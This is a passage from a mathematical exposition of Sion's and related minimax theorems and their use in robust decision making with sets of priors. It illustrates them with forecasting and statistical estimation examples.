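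Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002), in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, point out that von Neumann's 1928 paper already covered continuous payoffs of this kind on simplices, although most later authors mention only the bilinear case. Nikaido (1954), in *On von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove a version for compact convex sets in infinite-dimensional spaces. This version assumes that the payoff is continuous in each variable separately.

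In *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958), Sion set out to unify the two lines of work. The usual tools didn't apply, because fixed-point theorems need continuity and Kneser's and Fan's methods need convexity. Sion instead used a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz about sets that cover a simplex. Simons writes in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs* that mathematicians believed for some time that proving Sion's theorem required either that theorem or Brouwer's. Ghouila-Houri showed in 1966 that the proof requires neither.

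| Theorem | The two sets | Shape of the payoff | Continuity of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1928 | Both simplices | Linear in each variable | Automatic |
| Kneser, 1952 | Both convex, one compact | Linear in each variable | Semicontinuous on the compact side |
| Fan, 1952–53 | One compact, neither has to be convex | Fan's condition on averages | Semicontinuous on the compact side |
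| Nikaido, 1954 | Both convex and compact | Quasi-convex and quasi-concave | Continuous in each variable |
| Sion, 1958 | Both convex, one compact | Quasi-convex and quasi-concave | Semicontinuous in each variable |

Sion's theorem covers losses that Fan's condition excludes, but it does not contain Fan's theorem, because it requires semicontinuity in both variables. Sion gave an example on the unit square in which the maxmin value is 0 and the minmax value is 1 because semicontinuity fails in one variable.

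### The theorem and its mirror image

Let A be the set of decisions. Sion's theorem assumes that:

- A is nonempty, convex and compact, and Γ is nonempty and convex;
- for every prior P in Γ, L(P, a) is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in a;
- for every decision a in A, L(P, a) is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in P.

It concludes that

min over a in A of [ sup over P in Γ of L(P, a) ] = sup over P in Γ of [ min over a in A of L(P, a) ].

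The losses must be finite numbers, and both sets must lie in spaces where addition and scaling are continuous, as they are in ordinary finite-dimensional space.

The left-hand side is the minmax value and the right-hand side is the maxmin value. The formula has "min" where the definitions had "inf" because a lower semicontinuous function attains its minimum on a compact set. So every prior in Γ has a Bayes decision. A worst-case decision also exists, because the worst-case loss is itself lower semicontinuous in a. For any c, the decisions with a worst-case loss of at most c are those with an expected loss of at most c under every prior. This set is an intersection of closed sets, so it is closed.

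In the mirror version, Γ is compact and A only has to be convex. The other assumptions stay the same, and the conclusion is

inf over a in A of [ max over P in Γ of L(P, a) ] = max over P in Γ of [ inf over a in A of L(P, a) ].

The mirror version follows from the first if we replace the loss by −L and exchange the players. The adversary then minimises −L over a compact convex set, and −L is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in P because L is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in P. The mirror version guarantees a least favourable prior instead of a worst-case decision. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) uses compactness on this side, applying Sion's theorem to a compact set of probability distributions and a convex set of gambles.

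### The proof for two priors

*Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (Komiya, 1988) proves the version in which A is compact. The maxmin value never exceeds the minmax value, so only the opposite inequality needs a proof. It is enough to show that, for every number α below the minmax value, some prior in Γ has a Bayes risk above α. The maxmin value is then also above every such α, so it is at least the minmax value.

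S(P, α) denotes the set of decisions whose expected loss under P is at most α. It is closed because the loss is lower semicontinuous in a, and convex because the loss is quasi-convex in a. The Bayes risk of P is above α exactly when S(P, α) is empty.

The main step of the proof concerns two priors, P₁ and P₂. If no single decision keeps the loss at or below α against both of them, then some mixture of P₁ and P₂ has a Bayes risk above α.

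To see why, let the two priors in the forecasting game be p = 0.2 and p = 0.7, and let α = 0.24. A forecast a has an expected loss of at most 0.24 when (a − p)² ≤ 0.24 − p(1 − p).

| Chance of rain p | Forecasts with an expected loss of at most 0.24 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.483 |
| 0.3 | 0.127 to 0.473 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 only |
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.6 only |
| 0.7 | 0.527 to 0.873 |

The intervals for p = 0.2 and p = 0.7 do not overlap. A forecast in the gap between them loses more than 0.24 under both values of p, and so under every mixture of them. The interval therefore cannot enter the gap as p rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and it cannot jump across. It must be empty for some p in between, and the Bayes risk at any such p is above 0.24.

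The general proof makes this precise. For t between 0 and 1, let P(t) be the mixture that puts weight 1 − t on P₁ and weight t on P₂, which belongs to Γ because Γ is convex. Suppose, for a contradiction, that S(P(t), α) is nonempty for every t.

1. The larger of L(P₁, a) and L(P₂, a) is lower semicontinuous in a, so it attains its minimum on the compact set A. That minimum is above α. Choose a number β strictly between α and the minimum. Then S(P₁, β) and S(P₂, β) have no decision in common either.
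2. Because the loss is quasi-concave in P, the loss of a decision under P(t) is at least the smaller of its losses under P₁ and P₂. A decision that loses at most β under P(t) therefore loses at most β under P₁ or under P₂. So S(P(t), β) lies inside the union of S(P₁, β) and S(P₂, β).
3. S(P(t), β) is convex, and a convex set is *connected*, which means that two disjoint closed sets cannot split it between them. It therefore lies entirely inside S(P₁, β) or entirely inside S(P₂, β). Call t "left" if it lies inside S(P₁, β) and "right" if it lies inside S(P₂, β). Every t has exactly one of these labels. The label of 0 is left and the label of 1 is right.
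4. If a sequence of left values converges to t, then t is also left. To see this, pick a decision a in S(P(t), α), so that L(P(t), a) ≤ α < β. Upper semicontinuity in P keeps the loss of a below β at values in the sequence close enough to t. So a belongs to S(P₁, β), and t is left. The same argument works for right values.
5. The left values and the right values are therefore two nonempty, disjoint, closed sets that together make up the interval from 0 to 1. This is impossible, because an interval is connected.

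So S(P(t), α) is empty for some t, and that mixture has a Bayes risk above α. The fourth step needs the extra level β because upper semicontinuity does not guarantee that the loss of a stays at or below α for nearby mixtures, only that it does not rise by much. The proof uses upper semicontinuity only along the line between two priors, where expected loss is linear and therefore continuous.

The argument shows that a suitable mixture exists without identifying it. Fan's proof, adapted from Kneser's, finds one by arithmetic. In the example, the forecast 0.4 loses 0.20 under p = 0.2, which is 0.04 below the threshold of 0.24. Under p = 0.7 it loses 0.30, which is 0.06 above the threshold. The ratio of these gaps is 0.04/0.06 = 2/3, the largest for any forecast that meets the threshold under p = 0.2. Among forecasts that meet the threshold under p = 0.7, the largest ratio of the gap below to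 the gap above is 0.02/0.08 = 1/4, at the forecast 0.6. A mixture with weight t on p = 0.7 makes every forecast lose more than 0.24 if t/(1 − t) is greater than 2/3 and (1 − t)/t is greater than 1/4. Both conditions hold when t is between 0.4 and 0.8, so the mixture's chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, as in the table.

Such a t exists only because the product of the two ratios is below 1. Fan proves that the product is always below 1 by averaging the losses of two decisions and finding a third decision whose loss is no higher than that average. If the loss is only quasi-convex, there may be no such decision, so Komiya uses connectedness instead.

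### From two priors to finitely many

If no single decision keeps the loss at or below α against all of the priors P₁, …, Pₙ, then again some prior in Γ has a Bayes risk above α. We prove this by adding one prior at a time.

The claim is immediate for one prior. Assume that it holds for n − 1 priors, and let S(Pₙ, α) be the set of decisions that meet the threshold against Pₙ. If this set is empty, Pₙ has a Bayes risk above α. Otherwise it is compact and convex, so we can treat it as the decision set of a smaller game. No decision in the smaller game meets the threshold against all of P₁, …, Pₙ₋₁, so by assumption there is a prior P′ in Γ under which every decision in S(Pₙ, α) loses more than α. Therefore no decision in the original game meets the threshold against both P′ and Pₙ. By the result for two priors, some mixture of P′ and Pₙ has a Bayes risk above α.

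A forecast for three possible states shows why this step is necessary. The loss is the Brier score, α is 0.6, and each of the three priors is certain of a different state. For any two of these priors, some forecast meets the threshold against both. With states 1 and 2, for example, the forecast (0.5, 0.5, 0) loses 0.5 in either state. But no forecast meets the threshold in all three states, because the average of its three losses is at least 2/3. The result for two priors therefore doesn't apply to any pair of the original three.

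The induction first restricts the forecaster to forecasts that lose at most 0.6 in state 3, all of which give state 3 a probability of at least 0.367. Each of these forecasts loses at least 0.70 against an even mixture of states 1 and 2, so this mixture can serve as P′. No forecast meets the threshold against both P′ and certainty of state 3, so the result for two priors applies. For example, putting weight 2/3 on P′ and 1/3 on state 3 gives the uniform prior, whose Bayes risk of 2/3 exceeds 0.6.

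### From finitely many priors to all of them

The prior set Γ may be infinite, but compactness of A reduces the problem to finitely many priors. Since α is below the minmax value, every decision loses more than α under some prior in Γ, so no decision belongs to all the sets S(P, α). These sets are closed subsets of the compact set A, so some finite number of them already have no point in common. The corresponding priors P₁, …, Pₙ are such that no single decision keeps the loss at or below α under all of them. The induction then gives a prior in Γ with a Bayes risk above α, which completes the proof.

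This last reduction can fail without compactness. For example, any finite collection of the intervals [1, ∞), [2, ∞), [3, ∞) and so on has a number in common, but no number lies in all of them.

The proof also implies that the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the full value using only mixtures of finitely many priors. In the forecasting game, the two endpoints are enough, because mixing them can produce any p between 0.2 and 0.7. Nikaido proved a similar result for both players when both sets are compact. For any tolerance, each player has a finite set of strategies such that restricting both players to mixtures of these strategies changes the game's value by no more than that tolerance.

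Komiya's proof compares losses but never adds or averages them. The computer-checked version in Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof assistant Lean, therefore allows losses that are not numbers. They need only an order with another level between any two levels, so that β can be chosen. Averaging does matter earlier, when the decision maker computes expected loss from the loss in each state, because an average of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex.

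The proof uses convexity mainly to obtain connected sets, and later theorems replace convexity with weaker conditions. Simons reports that in 1959 Wu proved a minimax theorem that uses connectedness instead of convexity throughout. *Sion's Minimax Theorem in Geodesic Metric Spaces and a Riemannian Extragradient Algorithm* (Zhang, Zhang and Sra, 2023) extends Sion's theorem to curved spaces, where shortest paths replace straight lines.

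### Equal values without a saddle point

When only A is compact, the theorem guarantees a worst-case decision but not a least favourable prior. An example is the earlier version of the forecasting game in which p runs from 0.2 up to but not including 0.5. The forecasts from 0 to 1 form a compact convex set, the prior set is convex but not compact, and squared error satisfies the other conditions, so the maxmin and minmax values are equal.

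The maxmin value is 0.25, which no prior in the set attains. To find the minmax value, take first a forecast a below 0.5. Its expected loss increases with p, and the supremum is the limit as p approaches 0.5:

a² + 0.5(1 − 2a) = 0.25 + (0.5 − a)².

If a is above 0.5, the worst prior is p = 0.2, as in the original game, and the loss is again more than 0.25. The equaliser 0.5 therefore still minimises the worst-case loss, and the minmax value is 0.25.

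Without a least favourable prior, the game has no saddle point. The forecaster cannot find the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss, 0.5, by maximising the Bayes risk and computing a Bayes decision, because 0.5 is not a Bayes forecast under any prior in the set. The method still works approximately. At p = 0.49, the Bayes risk is 0.2499 and the Bayes forecast is 0.49, whose worst-case loss is 0.2501. Adding the prior 0.5 to the set creates a saddle point without changing the maxmin or minmax value, so its absence has little practical importance here.

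The roles are reversed if the prior set is the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.7 but the forecaster must announce a number below 0.5. The mirror version of the theorem applies, and the prior p = 0.5 is least favourable because it attains the maxmin value of 0.25. A forecast a has a worst-case loss of 0.21 + (0.7 − a)², which approaches 0.25 as a approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so there is no worst-case forecast.

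### When both sets are compact

If A and Γ are both compact, both versions of the theorem apply. The decision maker then has a worst-case decision a*, the adversary has a least favourable prior P*, and the two values are equal. They are also finite, because the loss of a* is upper semicontinuous in the prior and so attains a finite maximum on Γ. Therefore (P*, a*) is a saddle point. In the original forecasting game, p lies in [0.2, 0.7] and the forecast in [0, 1], so both sets are compact and the theorem guarantees that a saddle point exists without our having to calculate it.

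Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, proves more directly that a saddle point exists for continuous convex-concave payoffs on compact convex sets in finite-dimensional space. The proof modifies an argument of Nikaido's. It assigns each pair (P, a) a penalty, calculated by taking the amount by which L(Q, a) exceeds L(P, b), or zero if it does not, squaring it, and integrating over all alternative priors Q and decisions b.

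The penalty is zero exactly when L(Q, a) ≤ L(P, b) for every Q and b, which makes (P, a) a saddle point. Setting b = a shows that the adversary cannot gain by changing the prior, and setting Q = P shows that the decision maker cannot gain by changing the decision. In the forecasting game, the pair p = 0.5 and a = 0.5 has zero penalty, because L(q, 0.5) is always 0.25 and L(0.5, b) is 0.25 + (b − 0.5)².

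Since the penalty is continuous, some pair minimises it. Calder moves that pair slightly towards every other pair and uses convexity and concavity to show that the minimum penalty must be zero.

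## How does the theorem apply to a convex loss and a set of priors?

When the payoff is an expected loss, about half of the conditions of Sion's theorem hold automatically. With finitely many states, we only have to check that the prior set is convex, that the loss is convex in the decision, and that either the prior set or the decision set is compact. Kneser's older and simpler theorem is then usually enough.

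### The adversary's side

With states 1 to N, a prior P is a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and the expected loss of decision a is

L(P, a) = p₁L(1, a) + … + p_N L(N, a).

For a fixed decision, the expected loss is linear and continuous in the probabilities, and therefore concave and upper semicontinuous. Every loss function with finite values therefore meets the theorem's conditions on the payoff as a function of the prior.

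The prior set Γ has to be convex. If it isn't, we can replace it with its *closed convex hull*, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* notes that under a continuous loss this leaves worst-case losses unchanged, so the minmax value and the worst-case decision stay the same. The maxmin value may rise. Suppose Γ contains only p = 0.2 and p = 0.7 in the forecasting game. An adversary who commits first then secures at most 0.21, although the minmax value is 0.25. Adding all the priors between 0.2 and 0.7 raises the maxmin value to 0.25.

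When there are finitely many states, Γ is compact if it is closed, because probabilities are bounded by 0 and 1. Any list of requirements that certain probabilities or averages equal a number, or lie between two numbers with the endpoints included, defines a closed convex set. The range from 0.2 to 0.7 and the set of dice with mean 4.5 are both examples. The adversary's set is therefore normally compact, as the theorem requires of one side, so the decision maker may choose from an unbounded set such as the whole number line.

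### The decision maker's side

If the decisions form a convex set and the loss in each state is a convex function of the decision, then expected loss is also convex in the decision, whatever the prior. This is because expected loss is a weighted sum of the losses in each state, with nonnegative weights.

If the loss is not convex, the decision maker can randomise. A randomised decision that picks a₁, …, a_k with probabilities z₁, …, z_k has expected loss

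z₁L(P, a₁) + … + z_k L(P, a_k),

which is linear in the probabilities z. The payoff is then linear in each player's choice, so Kneser's theorem applies if Γ is compact. Frenk, Kassay and Protassov (2002), in *On Borel Probability Measures and Noncooperative Game Theory*, state the theorem in a form that requires semicontinuity only on the compact side. It does not even need a notion of when two decisions are close. So if Γ is closed and convex, there is nothing to check about the decisions at all. They can be numbers, plans or an unstructured list of options.

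With a convex loss, the decision maker gains nothing by randomising. Let ā be the average of the decisions a₁, …, a_k, weighted by their probabilities. *Jensen's inequality* is the statement that, for a convex function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values. For every state s, therefore,

L(s, ā) ≤ z₁L(s, a₁) + … + z_k L(s, a_k).

Announcing ā is at least as good as randomising in every state, and so under every prior. Under squared error, the improvement equals the variance of the random forecast. For the earlier coin toss between 0.3 and 0.7, it is 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04.

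When the loss is convex, the maxmin and minmax values are equal with or without randomising. With randomising, they are equal by Kneser's theorem. Ruling out randomising leaves the maxmin value unchanged, because randomising never lowers a Bayes risk, and leaves the minmax value unchanged by Jensen's inequality.

The argument from Kneser and Jensen also covers some convex losses that fail one of Sion's conditions. For example, suppose the loss increases by 0.1 when the forecast is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The loss remains convex, because a convex function may jump up at the ends of an interval. But it is no longer lower semicontinuous in the forecast, which Sion's theorem requires it to be.

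### A value first, then a worst-case decision

Grünwald and Dawid state the finite-state result as two theorems, both of which allow the decision maker to randomise. By their Theorem 5.1, if the loss is bounded and the prior set Γ is closed and convex, then the game has a finite value and a least favourable prior, meaning a prior in Γ that attains this value.

The bound on the loss excludes logarithmic loss, which is infinite when the forecast gives probability zero to the outcome that occurs. Kneser's theorem requires only finite losses, so we can handle logarithmic loss by leaving out every forecast that gives any outcome probability zero. The remaining forecasts form a convex set on which the loss is always finite, and the conclusions of Theorem 5.1 follow.

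Theorem 5.1 does not guarantee that a worst-case decision exists. The earlier game where the forecaster must announce a number below 0.5 has none. Theorem 5.2 adds a condition that ensures one exists. A decision's *risk vector* lists its losses in the N states, and the *risk set* contains the risk vectors of all randomised decisions. If the risk set is closed and Γ is convex, there is a worst-case decision.

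The forecasting game illustrates the condition. A forecast a has the risk vector (a², (1 − a)²), whose first entry is the loss in dry weather. As a rises from 0 to 1, this point moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0) along a curve that bends towards the origin and passes through (0.25, 0.25). Randomising adds the points between the curve and the straight line joining its ends, and the resulting risk set is closed. If the forecast must be below 0.5, the curve approaches (0.25, 0.25) but never reaches it. The risk set is then not closed, because it lacks (0.25, 0.25), the risk vector of the forecast 0.5, which would minimise the worst-case loss.

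The proof of Theorem 5.2 is short. Suppose first that Γ is closed, and let V be the value from Theorem 5.1.

1. Take a sequence of randomised decisions whose worst-case losses approach V.
2. Their risk vectors are bounded, so some subsequence of them converges. The limit lies in the risk set because the set is closed, so it is the risk vector of some decision a*.
3. Under any prior Q in Γ, the expected loss of a* is the limit of the expected losses along the subsequence, because expected loss depends continuously on the risk vector. That limit is at most V, so a* loses at most V under every prior in Γ.
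4. Under the least favourable prior P*, every decision loses at least V. So a* loses exactly V under P*, and (P*, a*) is a saddle point.

If Γ is not closed, the same argument works for its closure. Taking the closure doesn't change the worst-case decision, but P* may lie outside Γ, as it did when p ran from 0.2 up to but not including 0.5.

In practice the risk set is usually closed. Grünwald and Dawid point out that it is closed whenever the risk vectors of the non-randomised decisions form a closed set. This holds if there are finitely many decisions, or if the decisions form a compact set and the loss is continuous.

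A counterpart of the two theorems, with the roles of decisions and states swapped, covers finitely many decisions and any number of states. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) quotes it from a 1954 book by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick. Under this theorem, the game has a value and the statistician has a minimax strategy. Nature is also guaranteed an optimal pure strategy if the set of risk vectors is closed and convex, where each vector lists the risks of all the decisions in one state.

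*Bayesimax Theory* derives its saddle point from Sion's theorem, a compact set of priors, and the assumption that every prior has a Bayes decision. This assumption is weaker than requiring a closed risk set and is not enough, because it does not guarantee that a worst-case decision exists, as the following example shows.

A minimax decision may not exist even when every prior has a Bayes decision. Suppose a forecaster can say "no rain", which loses 0 if it stays dry and 1 if it rains, or choose a number x greater than 0.75 and at most 1, which loses x if it stays dry and 1 − x + (x − 0.75)² if it rains. The forecaster may randomise, and every prior is allowed. "No rain" is a Bayes decision if the chance of rain is at most 0.5, and one of the numbers is if the chance is higher. The Bayes risk is largest when the chance of rain is 0.5, where it equals 0.5. The forecaster can bring the worst-case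 expected loss as close to 0.5 as they like by choosing an x just above 0.75 with probability 2/3 and saying "no rain" otherwise, but they cannot reach 0.5. The two losses of every number x add up to more than 1, so a decision with an expected loss of at most 0.5 in both states could put no weight on the numbers. That would leave only "no rain", which loses 1 if it rains. The risk set is not closed, because it lacks the limit point (0.75, 0.25).

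### Losses that are only quasi-convex

Sion's theorem requires only quasi-convexity in the decision, so it might apply to losses that level off. Suppose the state x is either 0 or 3, the decision a is any number from 0 to 3, and the loss is min(|a − x|, 1). The loss equals the size of the error up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger errors. In each state the loss is continuous and quasi-convex, because the decisions whose loss is at most a given amount form an interval. The adversary may choose any prior over the two states.

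| Decision | Loss if x = 0 | Loss if x = 3 | Expected loss at even odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fair coin between 0 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No number is within 1 of both 0 and 3, so every non-randomised decision loses 1 in at least one state. The minmax value without randomising is therefore 1. If the probability of x = 3 is p, the best decision is 0 or 3, and the Bayes risk is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The maxmin value is therefore 0.5.

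Sion's theorem does not apply because the payoff is the *expected* loss, which is not quasi-convex. At even odds, the decisions with an expected loss of at most 0.6 form two separate intervals, from 0 to 0.2 and from 2.8 to 3, but the proof of Sion's theorem needs this set to be connected. Tossing a coin between 0 and 3 lowers the minmax value to 0.5, and Kneser's theorem guarantees that randomising makes the maxmin and minmax values equal.

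An average of quasi-convex losses can fail to be quasi-convex even if the loss in each state depends on a different part of the decision. *Decomposable sums and their implications on naturally quasiconvex risk measures* (2022) shows that a sum whose terms each depend on a separate variable is quasi-convex only under an extra condition on how convex the terms are. For example, a plan (a₁, a₂) might have a loss of √|a₁| in one state and √|a₂| in the other. At even odds, the plans (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an expected loss of 0.5, but the plan halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has an expected loss of about 0.71.

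The averages are sometimes quasi-convex, but these cases tend not to need Sion's theorem. If the decision is a single number and the same number is best in every state, each loss and every average falls up to that number and rises after it, but the choice is then trivial. A more useful case is a convex problem with the decision expressed on a different scale. Suppose the forecaster with squared-error loss announces the odds of rain, p/(1 − p), instead of the probability. The loss in dry weather then levels off as the odds grow, so it is not convex in the odds. Expected loss is still quasi-convex, because an interval of probabilities corresponds to an interval of odds. Sion's theorem applies directly, but converting the odds back into probabilities gives a convex loss and the same conclusion. Fan's theorem doesn't need the conversion, because it requires only that some announcement do at least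 as well as the average of two others.

### Regret measured state by state

The adversary's payoff need not be the loss itself. Under minimax regret, the payoff in each state is the loss minus the smallest loss attainable in that state, m(s). Its expected value is

L(P, a) − [p₁m(1) + … + p_N m(N)].

The term in brackets is linear in the prior and does not depend on the decision. Expected regret is therefore linear in the prior, like expected loss, and convex in the decision whenever expected loss is, so all the results above carry over. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* treats the two criteria together in this way.

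The criteria can still recommend different decisions, because the bracketed term changes which prior is least favourable. Suppose rain adds 0.3 to the forecaster's loss whatever they announce, and p may be anything from 0.2 to 0.7. The Bayes risk becomes p(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is largest at p = 0.65. The forecast that minimises worst-case expected loss is therefore 0.65, and its loss is 0.4225 whether or not it rains. Regret subtracts the unavoidable 0.3, so minimising worst-case regret gives the same forecast as the original game, 0.5.

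The forecaster is already worse off when it rains, so the worst-case rule for loss raises the forecast, which reduces the forecasting error when it rains and increases it when it doesn't. It seems odd to raise a forecast because of a loss that no forecast can change, and using regret instead of loss avoids this.

A different kind of regret compares each decision with the best decision for the prior, not for the state. This regret is the expected loss minus the Bayes risk. Because the Bayes risk is concave in the prior, the regret is convex in the prior instead of concave, and the theorems do not apply directly.

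### Penalties for implausible priors

A prior set treats every prior inside it as equally plausible and ignores every prior outside it. A more gradual approach lets the adversary choose any prior but charges a penalty c(P) for implausible ones. The payoff is then

L(P, a) − c(P).

If the penalty c is convex and lower semicontinuous, then −c is concave and upper semicontinuous, so the payoff is concave and upper semicontinuous in the prior. The penalty does not depend on the decision, so the payoff remains convex in the decision.

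Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, use payoffs of this form for a researcher who suspects that a statistical model is wrong. The adversary chooses the distribution of the data, and the penalty is zero at the distribution that the model implies. Economists call preferences of this kind *variational*. They include several familiar rules:

- If the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the adversary is simply confined to the set. This is the rule for a set of priors, and the certainty-independence axiom of Gilboa and Schmeidler singles it out.
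- If the penalty is a multiple of Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], where q is the model's distribution, the preferences are called *multiplier preferences*. This sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which appeared earlier as the cost of announcing q when the true probabilities are p.
- Andrews and colleagues introduce a combination in which the adversary must respect certain constraints and also pays the divergence penalty. It suits a researcher who trusts some averages that the model implies but not the whole distribution.

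The forecasting game shows the effect of a penalty. Suppose the forecaster's best guess for the chance of rain is 0.3, every p from 0 to 1 is allowed, and the penalty is k(p − 0.3)². For a given p, the smallest attainable payoff is p(1 − p) − k(p − 0.3)². This is largest at

p = 0.3 + 0.2/(1 + k).

The worst-case forecast is the same number, because the penalty does not change which forecast is best under a given prior. The forecast is 0.5 with no penalty (k = 0), 0.4 for k = 1 and 0.35 for k = 3, and it approaches the best guess of 0.3 as k grows.

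The penalty also changes the guarantee. For k = 1, the value of the penalised game is 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.23, so the forecast 0.4 has an expected loss of at most 0.23 + (p − 0.3)² for every p. Andrews and colleagues note that minimising the worst-case penalised loss minimises an upper bound on the expected loss, and that this bound is looser for less plausible distributions.

The penalised payoff is concave in the prior but usually not linear, so Kneser's theorem no longer covers it, though Fan's and Sion's theorems do. The adversary still has no reason to randomise, because the expected loss under the average of several priors equals the average of their expected losses, and by Jensen's inequality its penalty is no greater than the average of their penalties.

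Sion's theorem requires finite payoffs, but penalties can be infinite. *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2025) handles this problem in a game where the payoff is a cost minus a penalty that reflects the observed data. It restricts the adversary to distributions whose penalty stays below a large bound. To see why this changes nothing, suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that some prior has zero penalty. A prior with a penalty above 1 gives the adversary a negative payoff, which is worse than the payoff from the zero-penalty prior, so we can drop all such priors. The remaining set is convex because the penalty function c is convex, and closed because c is lower semicontinuous. With finitely many states, it is therefore compact. The paper also warns that if regret replaces the cost, the payoff is typically not concave in the parameter that the adversary chooses.

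### Checking the conditions in practice

The theorem's conditions are easiest to check when both sets are compact and the payoff is continuous. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) studies a game of this kind in which quantum states take the place of priors. The payoff is linear in the adversary's choice and convex in the decision maker's. The paper uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem instead of Sion's. Each player's set of best replies is nonempty, compact and convex, so Kakutani's theorem gives a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, and such a pair is a saddle point.

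Calder's theorem requires both sets to have an interior, a condition that is easy to overlook. The priors on three states form a flat triangle in three-dimensional space, so the set has no interior there. The third probability follows from the first two, so each prior can be described by those two alone. The triangle then lies in a plane, where it has an interior.

More work is needed when the payoff is not linear in the distributions. Gül (2026), in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*, considers a tester who must decide which of two distributions, G₀ or G₁, produced a long series of observations. The tester knows each distribution only approximately, so the adversary may choose each from a neighbourhood of a nominal distribution. The payoff is

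D(u) = Σ g₁(x)ᵘ g₀(x)¹⁻ᵘ,

or the corresponding integral, where g₀ and g₁ are the probabilities or densities and u is a number from 0 to 1 that the tester chooses to minimise D(u). After n observations, the probability of error shrinks roughly like the nth power of this minimum. The adversary wants the minimum to be as large as possible.

Gül checks each of Sion's conditions. D(u) is continuous and convex in u for fixed distributions, because each term is an exponential function of u. It is continuous and jointly concave in the two distributions for fixed u, because each term is a weighted geometric mean. The interval from 0 to 1 is convex and compact. The neighbourhoods are convex because Gül defines them by an upper limit on a convex divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The order of moves therefore does not affect the value.

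With only two outcomes, heads and tails, each neighbourhood is an interval. Suppose the chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.3 under G₀ and between 0.7 and 0.8 under G₁. The adversary picks the two chances that are hardest to tell apart, 0.3 and 0.7, and the tester's best reply is u = 0.5. The value is 2√0.21 ≈ 0.917. If the chances were 0.2 and 0.8, the value would be 0.8 and the error would shrink much faster.

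Gül establishes compactness only for the interval of values of u. Sion's theorem alone therefore implies that the maxmin and minmax values are equal and that a best u exists, but it does not guarantee a least favourable pair of distributions. Gül uses first-order conditions to derive the pair. With finitely many outcomes, the neighbourhoods are closed and bounded, so a least favourable pair always exists.

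## What changes when there are infinitely many states?

A closed prior set is always compact when there are finitely many states, which was enough to make the maxmin and minmax values equal. It may not be compact when there are infinitely many. If the state can be any real number, for example, the adversary can keep moving probability further out, and the resulting priors do not converge to any prior. One remedy is to rely on a compact set of decisions instead, which guarantees equal values and a worst-case decision. Another is to restrict the prior set so that the adversary cannot move probability out indefinitely, which guarantees a least favourable prior.

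### Data, decision rules and risk

Problems with infinitely many states often come from statistics. The state is an unknown parameter θ, and the decision is a *decision rule* δ, a plan for acting on data X whose distribution depends on θ. The rule may randomise. Its *risk* at θ is its expected loss when the parameter is θ. Averaging the risk over a prior P gives the expected loss L(P, δ), which is still linear in P.

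The standard example is a measurement with a normally distributed error. X has the distribution N(θ, 1), which is normal with mean θ and variance 1, and θ can be any real number. The decision maker announces an estimate of θ and loses the squared error. A rule that announces cX, for some fixed number c, has the error c(X − θ) − (1 − c)θ, so its risk is

c² + (1 − c)²θ².

Announcing X has a risk of 1 for every θ. Announcing X/2 has a risk of 0.25 + 0.25θ², which is below 1 if θ² is less than 3 and grows without limit as |θ| increases.

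### Three notions of convergence

A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set, so compactness depends on what "converges" means. In finite-dimensional space the usual notions agree. For priors on the real line they do not:

- Priors converge in *total variation* if the largest difference between the probabilities they and the limit give to any event shrinks to zero.
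- They converge *weakly* if the average of every bounded continuous function of θ converges to its average under the limit.
- They converge *vaguely* if this holds for every continuous function that is zero outside some bounded interval.

The table applies these definitions to two sequences of priors.

| Notion of convergence | Certainty that θ = 1/n | Certainty that θ = n |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | No limit | No limit |
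| Weak | Certainty that θ = 0 | No limit |
| Vague | Certainty that θ = 0 | A limit with total probability zero |

Under vague convergence, probability can disappear, because functions that are zero far from the origin do not register what happens there.

*Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems* (Delatte, 2026) describes the choice of a notion of convergence as a trade-off between compactness and semicontinuity. An existence proof needs both. With a coarser notion, such as vague convergence, more sequences converge and more sets are compact. But the condition for semicontinuity must then hold along more sequences, so fewer functions are semicontinuous.

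### Compactness on the decision side

In 1955 the statistician Lucien Le Cam found a notion of convergence, based on averages rather than individual values, that makes the set of all decision rules compact. Rules δ₁, δ₂, … converge to δ if, for every continuous function of the action and every integrable weighting of the data, the function's weighted average under δₙ converges to its weighted average under δ.

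Suppose, for example, that X lies between 0 and 1, and that the nth rule announces the nth binary digit of X. For almost every value of X, the announcements keep switching between 0 and 1, so the rules do not converge value by value. But when n is large, the nth rule announces 1 on about half of any given interval of X. In Le Cam's sense, the rules therefore converge to a rule that ignores X and tosses a fair coin. The set has to include randomised rules because a sequence of non-randomised rules can have a randomised limit.

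Delatte proves compactness assuming that the actions form a compact set and that the possible distributions of the data all have densities with respect to a common measure, as normal distributions do. Hable (2007), in *Data-Based Decisions under Imprecise Probability and Least Favorable Models*, uses a version of the result due to Le Cam, which avoids the need for densities by slightly enlarging the set of rules. Ordinary randomised rules come arbitrarily close to every rule in the enlarged set.

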